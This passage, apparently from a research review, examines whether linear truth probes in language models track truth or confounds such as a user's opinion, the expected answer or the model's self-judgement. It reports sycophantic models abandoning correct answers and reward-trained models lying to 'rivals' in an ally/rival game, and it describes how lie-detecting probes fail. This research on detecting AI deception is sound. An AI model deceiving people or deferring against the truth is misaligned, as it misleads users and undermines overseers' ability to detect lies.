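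A probe can do well on all the remaining checks and still follow the professor instead of the truth. A CCS probe that does this can have a low loss and give confident, consistent answers on new problems. It may also give the same answers when retrained from a different starting point. The number-comparison probe may be nearly perfect on held-out number comparisons, but these contain no professor, so they don't test whether the probe would follow one. An ordinary benchmark has the same limitation if it lacks the distraction that occurs in actual use.

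Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on labeled datasets that imitate the difficulties of the intended use. They caution that real tasks may have difficulties that no one thought to include. They did not study AI systems that deliberately interfere with such methods.

If researchers already suspect a particular distraction, they can also test for it without labels. For example, changing the professor's number in a prompt doesn't change which solution is right, so a probe whose answer changes with the number is responding to the professor's opinion. This test is harder to apply to political leaning, because turning a left-wing statement into a right-wing one usually changes the factual claim too.

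## Fact-trained probes tested on sycophantic answers

Number comparisons are a very narrow sample of true and false claims, so a probe trained on more varied facts might be less affected by a stated opinion. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth and tested them on sycophantic answers, which a model gives to suit a user's opinion.

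### Five types of truth

The five types, each with an example from the paper, are:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims, half of them true, for each type of truth except ethical truth. Some of the false claims contain "not", while others have a wrong number or name, so a probe can't do well just by detecting negation. In each prompt, the user asks for a fact and the claim is the assistant's reply. The ethical data are 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, each followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

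The main model is instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. The probes are logistic regressions on layer 33 activations averaged over the reply. Ying and colleagues chose this setup because it transferred well among the five types. They did not use the sycophantic answers to choose it.

### Collecting sycophantic answers

The researchers built the sycophancy dataset in four steps:

1. They asked the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using only science and technical subjects.
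2. They asked each question again, but now the prompt began with a biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who named the answer they believed was right.
3. They kept the cases where the model switched from its original answer to the user's.
4. They paired each of these with a control that had the same question and biography, but where the user named the model's original answer and the model gave that answer again.

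Suppose the model first answers A. In the sycophantic example, the user says D and the model answers D. In the control, the user says A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't separate the two examples by detecting agreement.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used data with a weaker safeguard against probes that only detect agreement. All their sycophantic replies agree with a professor's false claim, and 29 percent of their honest replies agree with a true one. They point out that a probe that only detects agreement gets those honest replies wrong. It would still rank the other 71 percent correctly against the sycophantic replies and tie on the 29 percent, for an AUROC of 0.71 + ½ · 0.29, or 0.855.

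### How often models defer

Llama 3.3 70B gave sycophantic answers only 8.5 percent of the time. It did so less often when its original answer was correct or when it was confident. Models deferred far more in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who gave seven models of up to 8 billion parameters MMLU questions along with a wrong opinion from the user. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

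*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when a user doubts their answer, for example by asking "are you sure?". Gemma 3 4B abandoned 40.7 percent of its correct answers, and Llama 3.2 3B 51.7 percent.

These rates measure different things. Wang's team counts every match with the user's wrong answer, including matches that would have occurred if the user had given no answer. Genadi's team counts only correct answers that become wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model is also much larger than the others, which may have made it less likely to adopt the user's answer.

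Describing people in the biographies as professors and research scientists may not have added much pressure to agree. In Wang's experiment, agreement rates differed by no more than 4.4 points for any model whether users claimed to be beginners or experts, but saying "I believe" instead of "They believe" raised agreement.

### Detecting sycophancy is not the same as rating a claim

A sycophancy detector has to identify whether the user's opinion changed the model's answer, while a truth probe has to identify whether the answer is right. The table shows how the two can differ, using the question of which country Toronto is in.

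| Model's original answer | User's opinion | Model's final answer | Final answer correct? | Changed to suit the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canada | Canada | yes | no |
| Canada | United States | United States | no | yes |
| United States | United States | United States | no | no |
| United States | Canada | Canada | yes | yes |

In the third row, the model makes an honest mistake, and in the last row, the user corrects one. Even a perfect truth probe would misclassify both cases if it were used to detect sycophancy.

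Ying's team repeated the test using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, which leaves the first two rows. Every control answer is then right and every sycophantic answer is wrong, so the two tasks have the same labels. The results were about the same, so the honest mistakes and the corrections can't explain the original results.

The restricted test comes close to measuring whether a fact-trained probe can rate an answer while ignoring the user's opinion, but it contains no answers that disagree with the user. A probe that tracked the user's opinion would therefore give every answer a similar score and have an AUROC of about 0.5, the same AUROC as a probe that detected nothing. A low AUROC shows that the probe missed the truth, but not that it tracked the user's opinion.

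Keeping the model's reply fixed also makes the two tasks coincide. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses pairs of claims such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". In its sycophancy data, a user states one of the claims and the assistant agrees in the same words either way, so the label depends only on whether the claim is false. Like the absurd prefix in the 2022 experiment, the user's endorsement is the same in every example, so a probe can't classify the examples by opinion instead of truth.

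Wu and Wei trained and tested each probe on the same task, with up to a million labels. On the plain claims, the error (1 minus the AUROC) fell from 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. It also fell steadily with model size on the sycophancy task. The falsity of a user's claim thus seems easier to detect in larger models, at least for a probe trained on examples like those in the test.

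### Results on Llama 3.3 70B

Every probe scored above 0.95 when its training and test data came from the same domain. Probes also transferred well among the five types of truth. For example, one trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But fact-trained probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers. A probe trained on sycophancy also transferred poorly, scoring 0.60 on definitional truth.

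A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, about as well as the best single-domain probe, so the activations encode whether an answer is sycophantic in a form that a linear probe can use. But the joint probe had seen other sycophantic answers in training, so its success doesn't show that broad training on facts would have been enough.

The facts and the sycophantic answers also differ in more than the user's opinion. A typical fact is a complete sentence that the model can check from memory, while a typical sycophantic answer names a lettered option for a technical question. None of Ying's datasets has right and wrong answers to the same questions without a user's opinion, a control that would show how much of the drop comes from the opinion.

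### The "dishonest person" prompts

Another dataset tests whether probes respond to truth or to what the user expects. In the prompt, the user tells the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world," and the reply is a true or false statement. The researchers label false statements honest because they do what the user asked, and label true statements lies because they don't.

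Fact-trained probes scored about 0.55 here too, but with these labels a probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would score 0. A score near 0.5 means that the probes reliably detected neither factual truth nor compliance with the request. A probe trained on these prompts scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it tended to rank ordinary false claims above true ones.

The labels also keep the jointly trained probe's high score from being good evidence for a general direction of factual truth. To do well on every domain, the probe must score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false statements higher in the dishonest-person prompts. It may be detecting whether a statement is the kind of answer the prompt calls for, which coincides with truth whenever the user wants a fact. Such a probe could help catch a model that misleads its user, but it would be unreliable for checking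 facts.

### A similarity measure that matches transfer

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activation equally, but the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without this affecting their scores. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

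similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) on two independent dimensions with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes give almost the same scores, because the dimension where their weights differ hardly varies. Their ordinary cosine similarity is nevertheless (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, a value that indicates nearly opposite directions. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98.

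Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. A close fit is somewhat expected because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect on that data, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores should also do well.

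The measure is better for explaining a failure than for predicting one without labels, because the second probe must be trained on labels from the test domain. It also shows that low ordinary cosine similarity is weak evidence that two directions are functionally different.

### Base models and chat models

Ying's team suspected that the separation between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood came from post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. They trained probes on every type of truth except ethical and tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions.

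The smallest Llama model showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models did so only with a stronger penalty on large weights in the logistic regression, so the effect depends partly on how researchers fit the probe. Even the base models' 0.74 is far below what a probe trained on sycophancy can reach.

Post-training does not seem to change the truth direction for plain facts much. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained mean-difference probes on five sets of facts and tested them on a sixth. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the base model's activations were about as accurate as probes trained on the chat model's own. Their accuracy never differed by more than 4 percentage points, and on statements about cities the base model's probe scored 95.9 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the chat model's.

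These findings are compatible because the direction for plain facts can stay in place while post-training changes how the model encodes answers it gives to please a user. But some kinds of additional training change the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 between the directions before and after training that made Llama 3.3 70B broadly misaligned. By the argument above, this low similarity may overstate the practical difference.

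Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they have not shown that it causes the behavior. OPT, Falcon and Pythia, three of the seven models in Wang's study, had no instruction tuning and still chose the user's wrong answer at least 46.6 percent of the time. Post-training therefore can't be the only source of deference, though these three models might just have copied the letter in the prompt.

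### Layers, negation and difficulty

A fact-trained probe can fail even when no user is involved. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* evaluates logistic regression probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

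In the early layers, the probe had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of what the rest of the sentence said about them. As with stated opinions, this problem did not show up in tests on plain facts, where accuracy was high.

On simple facts, probes learned almost perpendicular directions with and without the question "Is the following correct?" Such instructions still improved some kinds of transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations scored 0.96 on simple facts without instructions and 1.0 with them. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly without instructions but scored 0.96 with them.

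Probes failed on harder questions, and more suitable training examples only partly fixed this. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on five cities scored 0.82. Many technical questions in the sycophancy data also take several steps to answer, which could explain part of the fact-trained probes' low scores.

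### Role-play and belief under challenge

Fact-trained probes held up better in Sturgeon's experiments with historical characters, but their performance depended heavily on the layer. When Sturgeon's team trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on bare text and applied it to the same kind of facts in chat format, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 and no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Ying's probes used layer 33 but were trained on chat-formatted data, so they did not need to transfer from bare text to chat.

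Sturgeon and colleagues also checked the probe against the model's behavior. After fine-tuning the model in a character's voice, they had it state one of the character's beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended 14.2 percent of the character's false beliefs and 64.9 percent of the true ones, so it also deferred to the challenge on many true claims.

The model defended false beliefs more often when the probe gave them higher scores, with the rate rising from about 7 percent at one standard deviation below the average score to 27 percent at one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it suggests that the probe measured something relevant to the model's behavior.

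This success doesn't contradict the failure on sycophancy. Sturgeon's probe rated short claims that the researchers had written, in a context that changed how the model spoke, while Ying's probes rated answers that the model had changed in response to an opinion about the same question. The role-play result is closer to the task of rating a claim while ignoring context, but a character's general outlook distracts less directly than a user who states an answer.

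### Different kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy may not have a single representation. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied two ways a model can give in when a user pushes back against its first reply. In factual sycophancy, the model accepts a false claim it had corrected, and in opinion sycophancy, it endorses an opinion after first staying neutral. For each kind of sycophancy and each model, they collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't, then trained logistic regression on the activation at the end of the conversation. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

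| Training data | Gemma 3 12B, factual | Gemma 3 12B, opinion | Llama 3.1 8B, factual | Llama 3.1 8B, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On Gemma, a probe trained on one kind worked well on the other. On Llama, probes transferred much worse, but training on both kinds together again restored high scores. Probes can therefore fail to transfer even when truth isn't involved, and whether they do can depend on the model.

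The dataset has no examples of honest agreement for comparison, so these probes might be detecting the wording a model uses when it gives in. That would make the poor transfer on Llama more surprising, because giving in is presumably worded similarly in both kinds of conversation.

Genadi and colleagues compared sycophancy with truth more directly, in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The truth and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Cosine similarity can mislead, but their steering experiment also suggests that the directions are distinct. Pushing Gemma's activations along the truth direction made its answers more accurate without reducing how often it abandoned correct ones. Pushing them against the sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7 to 34.4 percent, with little effect on the accuracy of first answers.

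### No general direction, or too little variety in training?

One explanation for the failed transfer is that the model has no general truth direction, only separate directions for different domains. The other is that a general direction exists, but training a probe on narrow data doesn't recover it. Ying and colleagues argue that both general and domain-specific directions exist, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them. Their main evidence for a general direction is that joint training succeeds.

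That evidence is weaker than it looks, because one probe can work on both domains even if they represent truth in unrelated directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers. Plain facts are at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, while answers to users are at (0, 1) if honest and (0, −1) if sycophantic. A probe trained on the facts has weights (1, 0), so it gives every answer to a user a score of 0 and has an AUROC of 0.5 on those answers. But a probe with weights (1, 1) is perfect on both domains because it adds the two directions together.

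Joint training would therefore succeed under either explanation. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training would distinguish them, because a general direction should work there and a sum of specific directions should fail. Ying's team acknowledges that its general directions may be such sums, and warns that even broadly trained probes may miss new types of deception.

Two other experiments suggest that domains share directions irregularly. When the researchers removed the information that predicts one type of truth and retrained the probes, the new probes transferred poorly to some domains but still worked on others. The researchers then looked for the simplest set of shared directions that could reproduce all the scores, and found that most directions in the set served three to six domains. This supports partial sharing, but the calculation favored simple solutions by design, and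 other arrangements may fit the scores almost as well.

They also added the learned directions to the activations of Llama 8B and measured how strongly it favored correct answers to 1,024 factual questions. Most domain-specific directions helped slightly, and the general one hurt slightly. However, the general direction was less likely to help on factual questions because it was learned partly from sycophancy data.

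Von Klinski and colleagues provide better evidence for the second explanation. They changed the training data and then tested probes on something the data did not contain. The table shows AUROCs for three fact-trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B in two of their role-play tests.

| Training data | True and false answers under the same character's prompt | Character privately believes the false answer |
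|---|---|---|
| Facts as bare text | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.885 | 0.791 |
| Chat replies, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last probe's training data also included one more topic. Its labels always followed factual correctness, even when the prompt asked for a wrong answer, whereas Ying's team labeled the dishonest-person prompts the opposite way. The training data contained no characters, so the probe had to generalize to them. At least in this setting, a widely useful truth direction existed, but training on ordinary facts had not been enough to find it.

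Narrow training data explain most of the failure for characters, but the question is still open for users' opinions because von Klinski's team did not test sycophantic answers. One could test this by training a probe on plain facts with random opinions added, so that half the opinions contradict the labels, and then applying it to the answers Ying's team collected. A high score would favor the second explanation, since the probe would have seen opinions in training but no answer that a model had changed to please someone.

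## When the training labels cannot tell truth from the expected answer

A supervised probe can learn something other than truth even if all its training labels are correct, because another property may match the labels just as well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a game in which a language model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is also the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be measuring either one. CCS has a similar ambiguity, since truth and agreement with a stated opinion can have equally low loss.

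### The ally and rival game

Each prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. It answers with one of two letters. A code in the prompt assigns one letter to 0 and the other to 1, and this code changes from prompt to prompt.

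Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. In the original version, they got a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and a penalty of 1 for lying to an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. Other models just had an instruction to lie to rivals.

Jayabahu trained logistic regression probes to predict the true bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One probe was trained only on ally prompts, and another on both ally and rival prompts. Jayabahu then measured how well each probe ranked held-out rival prompts by their true bit.

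### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally prompts, the true bit and the expected answer are the same label, so training a probe to predict either one gives the same weights and the same score for every prompt.

On rival prompts, let s₁ be the score of a random prompt whose true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of a random prompt whose true bit is 0. The probe's AUROC against truth is

A_truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

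The expected answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so measuring the same probe against the expected answer swaps the two groups:

A_expected = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Either s₁ is higher, s₀ is higher or they are equal, so the three probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

A_truth + A_expected = 1

The table shows an invented example with four rival prompts.

| Rival prompt | True bit | Expected answer | Probe's score |
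|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To compute the AUROC against truth, we compare the scores of A and B, which have true bit 1, with those of C and D. The prompt with true bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four comparisons, B with C, so the AUROC is 0.25. Against the expected answer, C and D should score higher. They do in the other three comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

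An AUROC near 0 against truth is thus an AUROC near 1 against the expected answer. It does not show that the model has stopped encoding the truth. Reversing the probe's scores would correct its ranking of rival prompts but spoil its ranking of ally prompts.

The identity holds only when the two labels are opposites on every test prompt, so it doesn't apply to random opinions, which match the truth half the time. In the eight-claim example at the start, the probe that tracks the opinion has an AUROC of 0.75 against truth and 1 against the opinion.

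### Training on both kinds of prompt

The table gives AUROCs against truth on rival prompts, using activations from the final layer.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on ally prompts | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reward-trained (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
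| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained, always tells rivals "1" | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-trained, always tells rivals "0" | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

On the reward-trained Gemma, the second probe ranked every held-out rival prompt correctly using the same activations as the first. Someone who had only the first probe might have concluded that training had taught the model to hide the truth. In the final layer of four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes was between 0.53 and 0.59. Reversing the sign of the first probe would have given −1, so the second probe was not just a reversed copy of the first.

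The reversal happened in the later layers. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe was perfect in earlier layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0 from layer 29 of 42 onward. Mallen and colleagues likewise found that probes were more likely to match Bob's answers in late layers.

Choosing the layer carefully may prevent some reversals. In three training runs with Llama, probes were most accurate on held-out ally prompts somewhere between layers 11 and 14 of 32. At those layers, accuracy on rival prompts stayed between 86 and 100 percent, even after the final-layer probe had reversed.

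### Why some probes did not reverse

The last two models in the table gave rivals the same answer every time. Their lying rates were near 50 percent only because the secret bit was 1 about half the time. Their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth. A probe that tracked a model's answer to rivals would have scored about 0.5, because that answer never changed.

The two Llama models started from the same weights and played the same game. Their training differed only in step size and batch size, but only one of their probes reversed. The training labels were compatible with both outcomes.

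An earlier analysis of negation suggests what decides between them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activation for a statement as

x = μ + τ·g + τ·p·q

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for statements without a negation and −1 for negated ones. The vector g encodes truth the same way for both kinds of statement, while the effect of q reverses when a statement is negated.

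If the training data have no negations, p is always +1 and the last two terms merge into τ·(g + q). No set of labels on these statements can separate g from q. A mean-difference probe then points along g + q, and on negated statements the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is proportional to

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe reverses if q is longer than g. Adding negated statements to the training data let Bürger and colleagues estimate the two vectors separately. g alone then distinguished true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, with an AUROC of 0.98.

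In the game, p would be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, so τ·p is the expected answer. Under this simplified model, an ally-trained probe reverses when the activations encode the expected answer more strongly than the true bit. That would make sense in the last layers of a model that is about to lie. It would also explain the two exceptions, since those models never learned to give rivals the opposite bit.

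Jayabahu found no simple behavioral measure that predicted reversal across all the models. Every probe reversed in the final layer when the model told allies the truth at least 98 percent of the time and lied to rivals at least 99 percent of the time. But the instructed Gemma's probe also reversed, even though that model lied much less often. An instructed Mistral model lied to every rival and its probe still scored 0.970, though it also gave allies the wrong answer 47 percent of the time.

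### Refitted and frozen probes

A separate problem arises when researchers train a new probe for each prompt or model they compare. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 differently worded instructions about how to answer rivals, without changing the model's weights. One wording was the reference. For each of the other 14, the study compared a refitted ally-trained probe, trained under that wording, with a frozen ally-trained probe, trained once under the reference wording.

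The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest with the most forceful wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out ally prompt correctly, so ordinary validation did not favor either one.

The frozen probe still worked under the forceful wording, so the refitted probe's low score depended on the direction found in retraining. The refitted scores alone would wrongly suggest that the wording had reversed how the model encodes truth. Differences in behavior don't explain the low score, because under another wording the model lied at almost the same rate (80.3 percent, compared with 80.5) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

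A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. In a second version of the game, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, because the prompt does not state it. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt in the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while probes refitted to it reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether a known direction still works, and a refitted one tests whether any linear probe can recover the information. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

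### How far the results extend

The most serious limitation is that the original prompts state the secret bit. A probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may just be reading a copy of the prompt, which is much easier than determining whether a claim about the world is true.

The version in which the model has to infer the bit partly addresses this. On an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of prompt was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probe was not reading a copied token. However, this model lied to only 54.5 percent of rivals and gave allies the right answer only 73.3 percent of the time. All three attempts to teach the inferred version with reinforcement learning failed, so the probe has not been tested on a model that reliably lies about something it has to work out.

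Training on both kinds of prompt also used about 700 examples, versus about 350 for ally prompts alone, and Jayabahu did not compare the two using equal amounts of data. Still, a shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the reversals, because it would normally push a probe's score toward 0.5, not toward 0. As with the joint training of Ying and colleagues, the better probe was also trained on labeled examples of the kind used in the test. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples.

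The game has only two possible answers, each a single letter. With more options, there are many ways to lie, and the two AUROCs no longer have to sum to one.

Finally, the model may not use the direction that the better probe finds. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. On the instructed Gemma, the ally-trained direction had a much larger effect on the answers. Schouten and colleagues' most accurate probe also had little effect on how the model processed a claim.

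### The same ambiguity with ordinary labels

Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so correctness labels nearly match labels for the model's own judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's judgement when the two conflict. Four models answered math problems and questions about film actors, then judged their own answers. Lu trained mean-difference probes on correctness labels from one subject and tested them on the other, using only correct answers that the model had judged wrong and wrong answers that it had judged correct.

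In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for self-judgment. The correctness and self-judgment labels are opposite on these examples, so the AUROCs for correctness were 0.126 to 0.433.

The training data contained some conflicts too, but too few to prevent this. A mean difference picks up part of the self-judgment signal whenever the two labels agree more often than they disagree. Lu selected questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgments, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

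Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar ambiguity between truth and obedience. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on facts as chat replies had an AUROC of 0.105. Adding training questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly raised the AUROC to 1.000, although none of them involved brackets. The improved probe's training data also included an extra topic, but leaving it out made almost no difference, so the instructions to answer wrongly probably explain the gain.

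Ruling out known alternatives may still leave others. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three of the team's tests for known alternatives, but 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same character's prompt.

### What this implies for stated opinions

Jayabahu did not test stated opinions, so applying the result to them is an inference. If the result does apply, labels can separate truth from the stated opinion only when the training set contains cases where the two disagree. The table shows four labeled claims and, for each claim, whether each of two unwanted rules would match its label.

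| Claim | Label | User's opinion | Rule: repeat the opinion | Rule: reverse the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | true | true | matches | doesn't match |
| Denver is in Vietnam | false | false | matches | doesn't match |
| Cats are mammals | true | false | doesn't match | matches |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | true | doesn't match | matches |

If the training set contains only the first two claims, which the user is right about, a probe can fit the labels perfectly by repeating the user's opinion. Adding more claims that the user is right about doesn't help. If the training set contains only the last two claims, which the user is wrong about, a probe can fit the labels by reversing the opinion. Training on all four claims rules out both strategies, which plain facts can't do because they contain no opinions.

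Lu's results suggest that a few disagreements may not be enough. If an expert is right about 90 percent of the training claims, a probe that repeats the expert's opinion matches 90 percent of the labels. Random opinions avoid this problem because they are wrong half the time.

The claims that an expert gets wrong are also the ones people are most likely to mislabel. If the labelers defer to the expert, every label will match the expert's opinion, and the training set will contain no disagreements from which a probe could learn to distinguish truth from that opinion.
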